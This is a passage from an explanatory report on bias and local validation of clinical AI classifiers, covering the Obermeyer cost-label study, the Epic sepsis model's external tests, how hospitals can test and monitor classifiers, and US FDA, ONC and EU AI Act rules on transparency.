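Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing a network using data from one hospital, including the obvious rule of choosing the network with the smallest gap there. They kept only networks whose AUC was close to the best, used each rule to pick one, and compared it with the network that turned out to be fairest at the new hospitals. Averaged over 42 tests, choosing the network that revealed least about a patient's group left smaller gaps than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital in Boston. The reported p-value is far too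 small to take literally, because it seems to come from resampling the same 42 tests 1,000 times. Choosing the network that reveals least about a patient's group is a reasonable way to decide between equally accurate networks, but it doesn't replace testing the chosen one on the patients it will serve.

Equalising error rates also has drawbacks. In the Boston tests of "no finding", networks with smaller gaps between groups in missed disease had larger gaps in calibration, so the same predicted risk corresponded to different actual risks in different groups. Developers can also equalise error rates by making results worse for the better-served group without improving them for anyone else. Yang and colleagues would not remove all information about groups, because a patient's sex, for example, affects the risk of breast cancer.

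### When cost stood in for illness

None of these corrections would have helped with the fault that *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found in a widely used commercial product. American health systems used the product to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Its developers wanted to predict who would need the most care, and they used the cost of each patient's care in the following year as the label. The inputs were insurance claims and did not include race.

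Outsiders can rarely examine a commercial algorithm this closely. Obermeyer and colleagues had its inputs, scores and label for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital, and medical records showing how ill those patients turned out to be. They could therefore compare the costs, and then the health, of Black and White patients with the same score.

| | Black patients | White patients |
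|---|---|---|
| Average cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the score for automatic selection | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm was well calibrated to cost for both Black and White patients, so a developer who checked it against that label would have found little wrong. But it was badly biased as a measure of health, because Black patients had to be considerably sicker than White patients to get the same score. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests showed the same disparity. They are a useful check because a count of diagnoses depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor.

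The two results are linked because, for the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, including transport, time off work, distrust of doctors and discrimination. An algorithm that predicts cost accurately has to reproduce this difference in spending. Adding more Black patients to the training data would only have made the algorithm reproduce it more precisely.

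To test the effect of a better label, the researchers trained three new models in the same way but on different labels, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Label | Black patients among those selected | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
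| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group it selected. That group then accounted for less of the spending and more of the illness, which better suits a programme for sick patients.

The paper's best-known figures, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, come from a different calculation. Obermeyer and colleagues started with the patients the original algorithm had selected and repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient with a sicker Black patient who had narrowly missed selection, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This calculation relies on how ill patients later turned out to be, which cannot be known in advance. The 46.5% therefore measures the size of the bias, while the change from 14.1% to 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

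Doctors made the final decision for many patients but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

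### Newer models

Foundation models, which learn from very large collections of data before developers adapt them to particular tasks, can still have different underdiagnosis rates for different groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested them on chest X-rays, using the same measure of underdiagnosis as Seyyed-Kalantari's team. In the Boston data, the rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20 percentage points. Bernhardt's objection applies here too, because disease is much more common in the older group. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review from October 2026, adds that gaps in foundation models can be wider for people in more than one disadvantaged group, such as Black women.

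The results for skin are similar. A December 2025 meta-analysis of 18 studies, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, found an overall AUC of about 0.88, but accuracy tended to be higher on lighter skin. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) tested medical models that combine images and language on photographs of ten common skin conditions. MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med both did worst on patients with the darkest skin, scoring 28.1% and 9.8% respectively. Random guessing would score about 10%. The photographs came from online atlases, whose diagnoses are less reliable than biopsies. The paper's purpose was also to present a competing model.

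Classifiers show signs of more equal performance across skin tones. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) found only a small effect of skin tone on Daneshjou's photographs. It also cites pooled analyses in which the AUC differs between skin tones by a few hundredths, compared with 0.09 to 0.15 for the three classifiers of 2022. The paper examines whether the mix of diseases now affects performance on new patients more than skin tone does, as an earlier study of a commercial system had suggested. If so, a developer who can pay for a few thousand more photographs should include rare diseases as well as dark skin.

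The gaps have therefore narrowed in some tests but have not closed, and the studies differ too much in their models, images and measures to establish a trend. They all concern images. Xu and colleagues' experiment gives a reason to worry about models that work from text, because editing the demographic details of a patient with signs of sepsis led one model to give a non-urgent answer. A single case cannot show whether such errors affect some groups more than others.

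## How can a hospital tell whether a classifier is safe for its own patients?

Epic Systems, the leading supplier of electronic records to American hospitals, offers a classifier that warns of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals were using the first version, the Epic Sepsis Model, when Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of it in 2021. Epic had developed the model from 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team measured an AUC of 0.63 at the university's health system.

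The test covered 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. The model updated each patient's score every 15 minutes. The researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, a threshold within the range Epic recommended.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

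Sensitivity was 33% and positive predictive value 12%, so staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they had reassessed patients at every alert, looking for sepsis within the next four hours, they would have needed 109 assessments per case, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021).

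In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains the gap between the two sets of figures. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and billing practices differ between hospitals. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when doctors would recognise sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and left out alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh considered Epic's definition of sepsis imprecise and of little clinical use, though he did not call the company's analysis wrong.

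Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes Epic's reply that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that each health system needs to tune the threshold for its own staff. But a higher threshold would have caught even fewer cases than the 33% caught at the low one, and the AUC of 0.63 doesn't depend on the threshold.

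Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. These were the patients with sepsis who triggered an alert but had not received antibiotics in time. Earlier treatment could have saved some of their lives, but staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each of the 183.

Later tests of the same model gave similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies and found an average AUC of 0.65. One of the studies covered nine hospitals in a single network, where the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 and was lowest at the two hospitals with the most sepsis. In 2024, Michigan researchers tested the model using only data from before patients with sepsis had received any treatment or tests for it.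 The model did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health care organisations still had the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had adjusted it first.

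| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

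The new version did better than the original at all four. It also seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When the researchers ignored every score after a doctor's first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

A hospital that copies another hospital's threshold can miss many of its own cases. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases if it had used Emory's threshold of 37.

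The last row covers patients who get no usable warning from the model. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the definition of sepsis within that hour and had no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded them. If the model detects 60% of the remaining 70%, it gives a warning for only 42% of all patients with sepsis.

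### Before anyone sees an alert

To check a classifier, a hospital can begin by comparing its patients with those in the training data. Other features may matter more than age, sex and ethnicity. The median age was close to 50 at all four health systems, yet 72% of Emory's sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% of Michigan's. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops during a long and complicated stay. A hospital that treats many transplant patients should therefore ask how many the training data included.

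Next, the hospital has to confirm that the inputs and labels mean the same thing as they did in training. A programmer and a nurse could trace each input in 30 patient records back to its origin, checking its units, what a blank or a zero stands for, and whether the value was available when the classifier made its prediction. A blood count that takes 20 minutes at one hospital may take two hours at another.

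A hospital also needs to check how a study labeled its patients, because AUCs based on different definitions of sepsis can't be compared. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as infected only if staff had taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. Under that definition, a patient with untreated sepsis counts as healthy, and an alert for that patient counts as a false alarm.

The hospital can then run the classifier on its own past records and, if the results are acceptable, run it silently on current patients. *Evaluation and Monitoring* calls this second stage shadow deployment. The classifier produces scores in real time, but staff don't see them. Silent running exposes faults that may not show up in old records, such as a laboratory result that staff enter hours late. It is also the last chance to see what happens to patients before the classifier influences their care.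 Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions silently, but the four health systems already relied on the alerts.

During the silent period, the hospital measures accuracy and calibration, first for all patients and then for each group. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, 2023) found that another commercial model, which predicts whether patients will get worse, performed differently across demographic groups. For the revised sepsis model, Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those they would expect from how common sepsis was in each group. But they compared AUCs, and two groups can have the same AUC while a single threshold catches 70% of cases in one and 50% in the other. A hospital should therefore also compare sensitivity at the threshold it will use.

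### How many patients are enough?

Suppose that 20 patients from a minority group develop sepsis during the silent period and the classifier detects 16 of them. Its sensitivity in the group is 80%, but 20 patients are too few for a precise estimate. A common formula for the 95% interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the number of ill patients and z is 1.96.

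| Detected | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |
| 8 of 20 | 40% | 22% to 61% |

If the classifier catches 90% of cases in the majority, we can't tell from the first row whether it does worse for the minority, because 90% is inside the interval. We can tell from the second row, where ten times as many patients make the interval about a third as wide and 90% falls outside it.

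The third row shows that a small sample can reveal a serious failure. If a classifier detects only 8 of 20 cases, the hospital doesn't need to wait for 200 cases before acting.

Cases from a small patient group accumulate slowly. A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year, 4% of them with sepsis, has 80 sepsis cases annually. If one in ten of those patients belongs to the group, the hospital would need two and a half years to collect 20 cases from it and 25 years to collect 200.

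### What a small hospital can do

Ten such hospitals could collect 200 cases in two and a half years by pooling their results, without exchanging patient records. Wong and colleagues ran the same analysis separately at each health system and combined only the results. To measure sensitivity, each hospital would only have to report how many cases the classifier detected and missed in each group.

Pooled results can hide poor performance at one hospital. A classifier might detect 160 of 200 cases across the ten hospitals, but 152 of 180 at nine of them and only 8 of 20 at the tenth. Patel and colleagues found that almost all the variation in the sepsis model's AUC reflected real differences between sites rather than chance. Each hospital should therefore compare its own count with the pooled figure, and choose partners with similar patients and equipment.

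A small hospital can do some checks that don't need many patients. Tracing inputs through 30 records takes it no more effort than it would a large hospital, and it can review every missed case instead of a sample. It can also ask the developer to test the classifier on local data, though it may have little power to insist. Slides from CHCANYS, an association of community health centres in New York State, list weak bargaining power with suppliers among the centres' difficulties, along with limited computing and small compliance teams. If none of these checks is feasible, the hospital could use NEWS2 instead, which its staff can at least check by hand.

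### Errors, thresholds and a rule for stopping

Clinicians should read the records of patients the classifier missed and patients it wrongly flagged, looking for something the errors have in common, such as a ward that records oxygen differently or dementia in patients flagged for confusion. They can also separate useful false alarms from useless ones. As Epic noted in its reply, some patients the model flags are getting worse for a reason other than sepsis, and a doctor would still want to see them.

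After that, the hospital can set the threshold instead of relying on the default, which can miss most of the people a classifier is meant to find. In *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, Washton and Toma (2026) trained a classifier on survey data to identify people who had misused prescription opioids. At the usual threshold of 50%, it was right for 86.7% of people but missed 61.5% of those who had misused the drugs. Only 11.7% of the sample had done so, so answering "no" for everyone would have been right for 88.3%. Washton and Toma chose a better threshold on a validation set and measured the result on a separate test set. A hospital should also use separate data for these two steps.

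The threshold also has to suit the number of staff. At Michigan, the revised model would have to newly flag about 50 patients a day to catch 60% of cases, and six or seven of those patients would develop sepsis. The hospital could silence repeat alerts for eight hours after the first, which Wong and colleagues found greatly reduced the number of alerts. The remaining alerts would be no more accurate, so a nurse or a team would still have to sort them.

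Before launch, the hospital should write down what results would make it switch the classifier off, because after a year of installation and training, people will be inclined to explain away bad ones. Suppose the hospital expects the classifier to catch 60% of cases and agrees to stop if it catches 50 or fewer of the next 100. If sensitivity is still 60%, there is about a 3% chance of stopping by mistake. If it has fallen to 45%, there is about an 87% chance that the rule will detect the fall. Applying the rule to four batches of 100 cases a year would give about a 10% chance of a mistaken stop each year, which seems acceptable.

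Other triggers could include a missing input or an update from the developer that nobody has tested locally. Somebody also needs the authority to act on these triggers. Duke University (2026) advises health systems to define who is responsible for the risks of each clinical AI tool for as long as the tool is in use.

### Monitoring a classifier that changes care

Accuracy becomes harder to measure once staff act on the alerts. Suppose a classifier flags 200 patients during the silent period and 100 of them go into septic shock, giving it a positive predictive value of 50%. After launch it flags 200 similar patients, doctors treat them early, and only 40 go into shock. Its positive predictive value has dropped to 20% because early treatment prevented shock in many of the patients it flagged. A hospital that judged the classifier by this figure alone might switch it off. If the developer retrained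 the classifier on the new records, it would learn that the warning signs are fairly harmless, much as the pneumonia models learned that asthma was.

Alerts can also make a classifier look better than it is. A doctor who sees an alert may order cultures and antibiotics just in case, and those orders count toward the definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used. The researchers looked for this effect by comparing the rate of sepsis before and after the new version's launch and found no significant change. But the original model had been producing alerts for years, so the earlier rate may have included the same effect. The researchers say the problem has no standard solution.

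A hospital can avoid part of the difficulty by monitoring things that the alerts don't change, such as how often each input is missing, whether the average score has shifted, and how many alerts each ward receives. To test whether patients benefit, it could introduce the alerts on one ward after another in random order and compare deaths and the time to antibiotics between wards with and without them. Withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients would give a clearer comparison, but staff who trust the classifier may consider that unethical.

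Hospitals will have to do much of this work alone. A federal rule requires suppliers of medical-record software to disclose how they test and maintain predictive tools, but it ends on 28 December 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) advises hospitals to require the same disclosures in their contracts.

### How many hospitals test their tools

The best figures on testing come from a 2024 survey by the American Hospital Association, which Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed for the US government. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 82% had tested at least a few of their models for accuracy on local data and 74% had tested for bias. Fewer had tested most or all of them:

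| Hospitals that checked most or all models | Accuracy | Bias | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals using predictive AI | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Over 400 beds | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Under 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Part of a hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |

The rows for particular types of hospital seem to use the same strict measure as the first row, although Chang and colleagues don't say so. In 2023, 63% of hospitals tested most or all of their models for accuracy and 44% did so for bias, and both shares have since risen.

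Belonging to a health system makes far more difference than size, probably because a central team can test a model once for every member. Central testing may also inflate the figures for member hospitals, because the survey asked about tests on data from "your hospital or health system". A rural hospital could answer yes if its parent had tested the model only on patients in a city. About half of the hospitals did not respond, one person answered for each that did, and 21% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested for bias.

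*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports from the 2025 survey that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI, but it gives no figures on testing.

### The Joint Commission's guidance

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, patient groups and technology companies. The guidance covers most of the steps above. Under it, hospitals should ask suppliers how they tested a tool, which populations they checked for bias, and whether they will test or adjust it on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. Hospitals should also check for bias before launch and during use, and monitor tools that influence clinical decisions more often than those that handle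 paperwork. When a tool contributes to harm or a near miss, they should treat it like any other safety incident and share the details confidentially with an independent body.

The guidance is voluntary and deliberately general. It sets no minimum number of patients for a test and no accuracy level below which a hospital should stop using a tool. In May 2026, CHAI (2026) added playbooks with more detailed instructions and examples, intended for organisations of any size, including community health centres.

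The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification the following week. It assesses whether a hospital has the leadership, data management, monitoring and training to use AI responsibly, but it does not validate individual products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. By the end of July, Hackensack Meridian Health, the largest health network in New Jersey, had become the first network to earn it, according to its *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026). A doctor at a certified hospital can expect someone to be responsible for checking the sepsis alert, but she would still have to ask how many cases the alert misses.

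## What must developers tell doctors and hospitals?

If a doctor asks how many cases of sepsis an alert misses, there may be no one with a duty to tell her. In the United States, a developer's duties depend on whether its software counts as a medical device and, until 28 December 2026, on whether the software comes with a certified medical records system. European Union law sets broader duties, but they will not apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028.

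### When decision software escapes device regulation

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can be one. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took some decision software out of the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current reading of the law. Software is exempt only if its intended purpose meets all four of these criteria:

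1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about a patient.

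Under the fourth criterion, the legal status of software depends partly on whether professionals can inspect its reasoning. A developer whose software meets all four criteria can sell it without asking the FDA for permission, and the developer makes the initial judgement about whether it does. The arrangement resembles the philosophers' dispute over explanation and validation. The law leaves professionals to catch errors if they can check the software's reasons, and otherwise lets the FDA ask for evidence that the software works. Heat maps did little to expose the biased classifiers in the Michigan experiment, which is a reason to doubt that professionals will catch errors when they are shown the reasons.

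Software that analyses medical images fails the first criterion, so a skin cancer classifier that reads photographs is a device even if it gives a perfectly faithful account of its reasoning. The FDA applies this even to photographs that weren't taken for a medical purpose, if the software analyses them for one.

Numerical data are harder to classify. The FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information and a continuous glucose monitor's readings as a pattern, but it acknowledges a continuum between the two. Routine vital signs taken at separate check-ups generally do not count as a pattern. A sepsis classifier that reads nurses' entries might therefore meet the first criterion, while one that reads continuous data from a bedside monitor would not.

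The exemption is also limited to software for professionals. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers is still a device, although under separate policies the FDA does not enforce device requirements for some low-risk products.

### Urgent decisions

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026, and replaced the new version on 29 January. Under the 2022 guidance, a risk score for a specific disease was a reason to regulate. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the 2022 approach added conditions with no clear basis in the statute and held back new products.

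The current guidance is more permissive. Under the third criterion, software should normally offer options, such as a ranked list of treatments, and not direct the professional's decision. But if only one recommendation makes clinical sense and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. Its examples come in pairs:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA does |
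|---|---|
| Predicts future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis based on guidelines | Analyses the image to produce the findings |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide an immediate response |
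| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |

The second pair differs in the inputs, and the other three pairs differ mainly in how urgent the decision is. The FDA thinks a professional facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. It adds that automation bias gets worse under time pressure.

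For this reason, a sepsis alert would probably fail the fourth criterion even if its logic were easy to follow. Suppose a program adds up NEWS2 scores from nurses' entries. Anyone can check the sum, but the program is meant to bring someone quickly to a patient who may be getting worse. Excluding urgent uses seems right for an opaque classifier. It may be too strict for a short sum, since the doctor treating the 70-year-old man needed only a few seconds to subtract the 3 points for confusion.

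### What a professional should be able to review

The FDA recommends that developers of non-urgent software provide several kinds of information, which cover most of what the doctor wanted to know about the sepsis alert.

Developers should name the intended users and patients. They should list the inputs and explain plainly how to obtain them, why they matter and how good their quality must be. They should describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and the general approach behind its recommendations, such as a panel of experts, a statistical model or machine learning. The description could include the algorithm's logic. The FDA wants this background even if the software is complex or proprietary.

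Developers should describe their data well enough for a health professional to judge whether the data represent her own patients. The FDA mentions subgroups, diseases, collection sites, sex and ethnicity, and suggests that she should also be able to check whether the developers used separate data for validation. Developers should report the results of clinical studies and identify groups in which the algorithm's performance is untested or varies widely. A pediatrician could then learn, for example, that nobody had tested a tool on patients under 18.

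For each patient, the output should flag missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs, much as COMPOSER does when it marks a case "indeterminate". It should also show the professional how the software applied its logic, for instance by matching the patient's findings to the criteria in a guideline. If the recommendation rests on a guideline, developers should give its date or version, so that a doctor can notice if, for example, a sepsis tool still follows an edition from before 2026.

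Users could easily leave this much text unread, so the FDA advises developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and make the rest available on request. It also says some developers may need to test whether users can understand the information.

A developer of an opaque classifier could satisfy parts of this list without revealing much. "A neural network trained on 400,000 hospital stays" summarizes the general approach but doesn't explain why a patient's score is high. A list of SHAP values would come closer, but the FDA's recommendations for the fourth criterion don't include testing whether such a list is faithful to the classifier's reasoning, so a developer could meet them with a plausible but wrong explanation. A warning about missing data would not have helped the man with dementia, because his entry for new confusion was present but wrong.

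The fourth criterion is law, but the FDA's advice on how to meet it is not binding. Developers may use another approach if it lets a professional independently review the basis for the software's recommendations.

### Classifiers that remain devices

Image classifiers and urgent alerts count as medical devices. Most new kinds of device need FDA authorisation before sale, so the agency may see evidence that a hospital never does. Reviews of the agency's public summaries found that they often leave out the age, sex or ethnicity of the test patients.

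In January 2025 the FDA published a draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that would narrow this gap. It recommended that manufacturers show how their training and test data represent the intended patients, and that they report performance for relevant subgroups. It also recommended that they consider giving users a model card, a short standard summary of what a model is for, how it was tested and where it may fail. FDA guidance is not binding, even when final. A manufacturer that ignored it might face more questions during review, but the draft gave hospitals no right to demand a model card.

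### The label for tools inside medical records

American hospitals had a different source of model cards for almost two years. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for medical-record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so developers have a strong reason to seek it.

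In late 2023 ONC finalised HTI-1, a rule that added requirements for predictive tools. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) gives 1 January 2025 as the date for the new criterion to replace an older one. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls it the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records.

The rule covered a wide range of software. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that it defined a predictive tool as one that derives relationships from training data and produces a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis". Suppliers did not have to offer such tools, but those that did had to provide information about them. This included tools built by other companies, according to ONC's *Decision Support Interventions*.

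The information took the form of 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic, they covered:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and patients, and its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developers validated it and how well it performed
- how they would maintain and monitor it

Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. Unlike the FDA's fourth criterion, the rule applied to both urgent and non-urgent tools, so the doctor's hospital could have looked up the label for a sepsis alert that came with its records system.

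The label described the tool in general but did not explain individual patients' scores. A supplier could also state that information about external validation was unavailable, which was useful for a hospital to know but left the tool untested.

Nonalgorithmic uses Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted prior authorisation to illustrate why it matters who paid for a tool. In the pilot, software helps to decide whether Medicare will cover a treatment, and the companies that supply the software earn part of their pay from savings on denied requests. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. Clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the software had not. The figures do not prove that the payment terms caused the refusals, and HTI-1 did not govern this pilot, but a buyer would want to know about the terms before relying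 on the software.

### Why the label is ending

ONC proposed in December 2025 to drop the label and released the final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* confirms that the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for three provisions that take effect on 1 January 2027. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that suppliers of certified software no longer have to display or update the source attributes for predictive tools. Certification audits will no longer check whether suppliers manage risks and watch for model drift, a gradual change in how well a model performs.

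According to Nonalgorithmic and other reports, the agency gave several reasons: clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* adds two more reasons for the proposal: a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit and the White House's policy of reducing AI regulation. ONC estimates savings of $1.55 billion, but that figure is for the whole rule, not the AI label alone. The rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revises seven others.

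Low use is a weakness in a label, but the information may still have been useful. The Dutch clinicians in the earlier interviews wanted to compare their patients with those in the training data, which is the kind of information the cards held. Clinicians may not have known where to find a card, or had time to read it during a shift. To create demand, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) told clinicians to ask their managers and suppliers to "show me the source attributes!" Hospitals also had little time to build the cards into their routines, because less than two years passed between the start of the requirement and the decision to end it.

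Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters on the label opposed removing it, and that some argued ONC was considering the wrong readers. A hospital's purchasing, safety and governance teams use such a label to choose a tool, and later to compare the supplier's promises with the results. A nurse may benefit from a colleague's use of the label without ever opening it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also objected. In a letter of 27 February 2026, his office compared the cards to nutrition labels and argued that they reveal whether a system may produce biased or incorrect results, for example by describing the patients in the training data (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). That is a little optimistic, because a hospital cannot tell from the make-up of the training data how well a system works for each group, though it can use that information to decide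 which groups to test.

The proposal would have removed 34 criteria, including all 13 on privacy and security, but the agency kept those 13 after most commenters objected. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investment newsletter, approves of the result because security, which buyers cannot easily verify, remains a federal matter, while explanations of AI are left to the market and other regulators.

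The distinction is hard to defend for training data. A hospital can measure a classifier's accuracy on its own patients, but only the developer can tell it who was in the training data. The same newsletter reports that small and rural providers worried most about losing the privacy criteria because they have the least power to obtain such features by contract. These providers will be in the same weak position when they ask for a model card.

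### What the nondiscrimination rule still requires

The nondiscrimination rule that ONC points to comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. In 2024 the health department explicitly applied it to "patient care decision support tools", which include paper charts and equations as well as AI. The rule places duties on hospitals, doctors and others who receive federal health funding, not on developers.

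These organisations may not use a tool in a way that discriminates on grounds of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure any of these characteristics, and to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination. The old kidney equation, which included a race term, is an obvious example. In November 2026 Nonalgorithmic still described the rule as the federal minimum for decision tools that the FDA does not review.

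That may slightly understate what is left. A tool that avoids FDA review through the Cures Act must still let professionals review the basis for its advice, although nobody routinely checks whether it does.

Searching for tools by their inputs can also miss serious bias. The commercial algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for illness did not include race, so a hospital looking for tools with race as an input would have missed it. A neural network that recognises race from an X-ray takes only pixels as input. The general ban on discrimination would still apply in both cases, but someone would have to compare results between groups to find the bias.

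ONC's argument is in some tension with its 2024 position, which presented the source attributes as information that could help clinicians comply with the nondiscrimination rule. HTI-5 relies on that rule as a safeguard but removes the duty to supply the information. A hospital can still ask the developer for it, and what counts as a reasonable effort under the nondiscrimination rule may depend partly on what the developer told the hospital.

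### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs such an assessment, so most classifiers that doctors use on patients would qualify. Their status doesn't depend on whether the decision is urgent, whether the software analyzes images or whether people can read the model. Three of the Act's articles closely match what a doctor would want to inspect.

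Article 10 requires providers to use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers are the companies that develop a system, or have it developed, and sell it under their own name. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, and must take account of the place and setting in which it will be used. The Act sets no minimum number of patients, so providers have some room to decide what "representative" means. They can also combine several datasets to meet these requirements.

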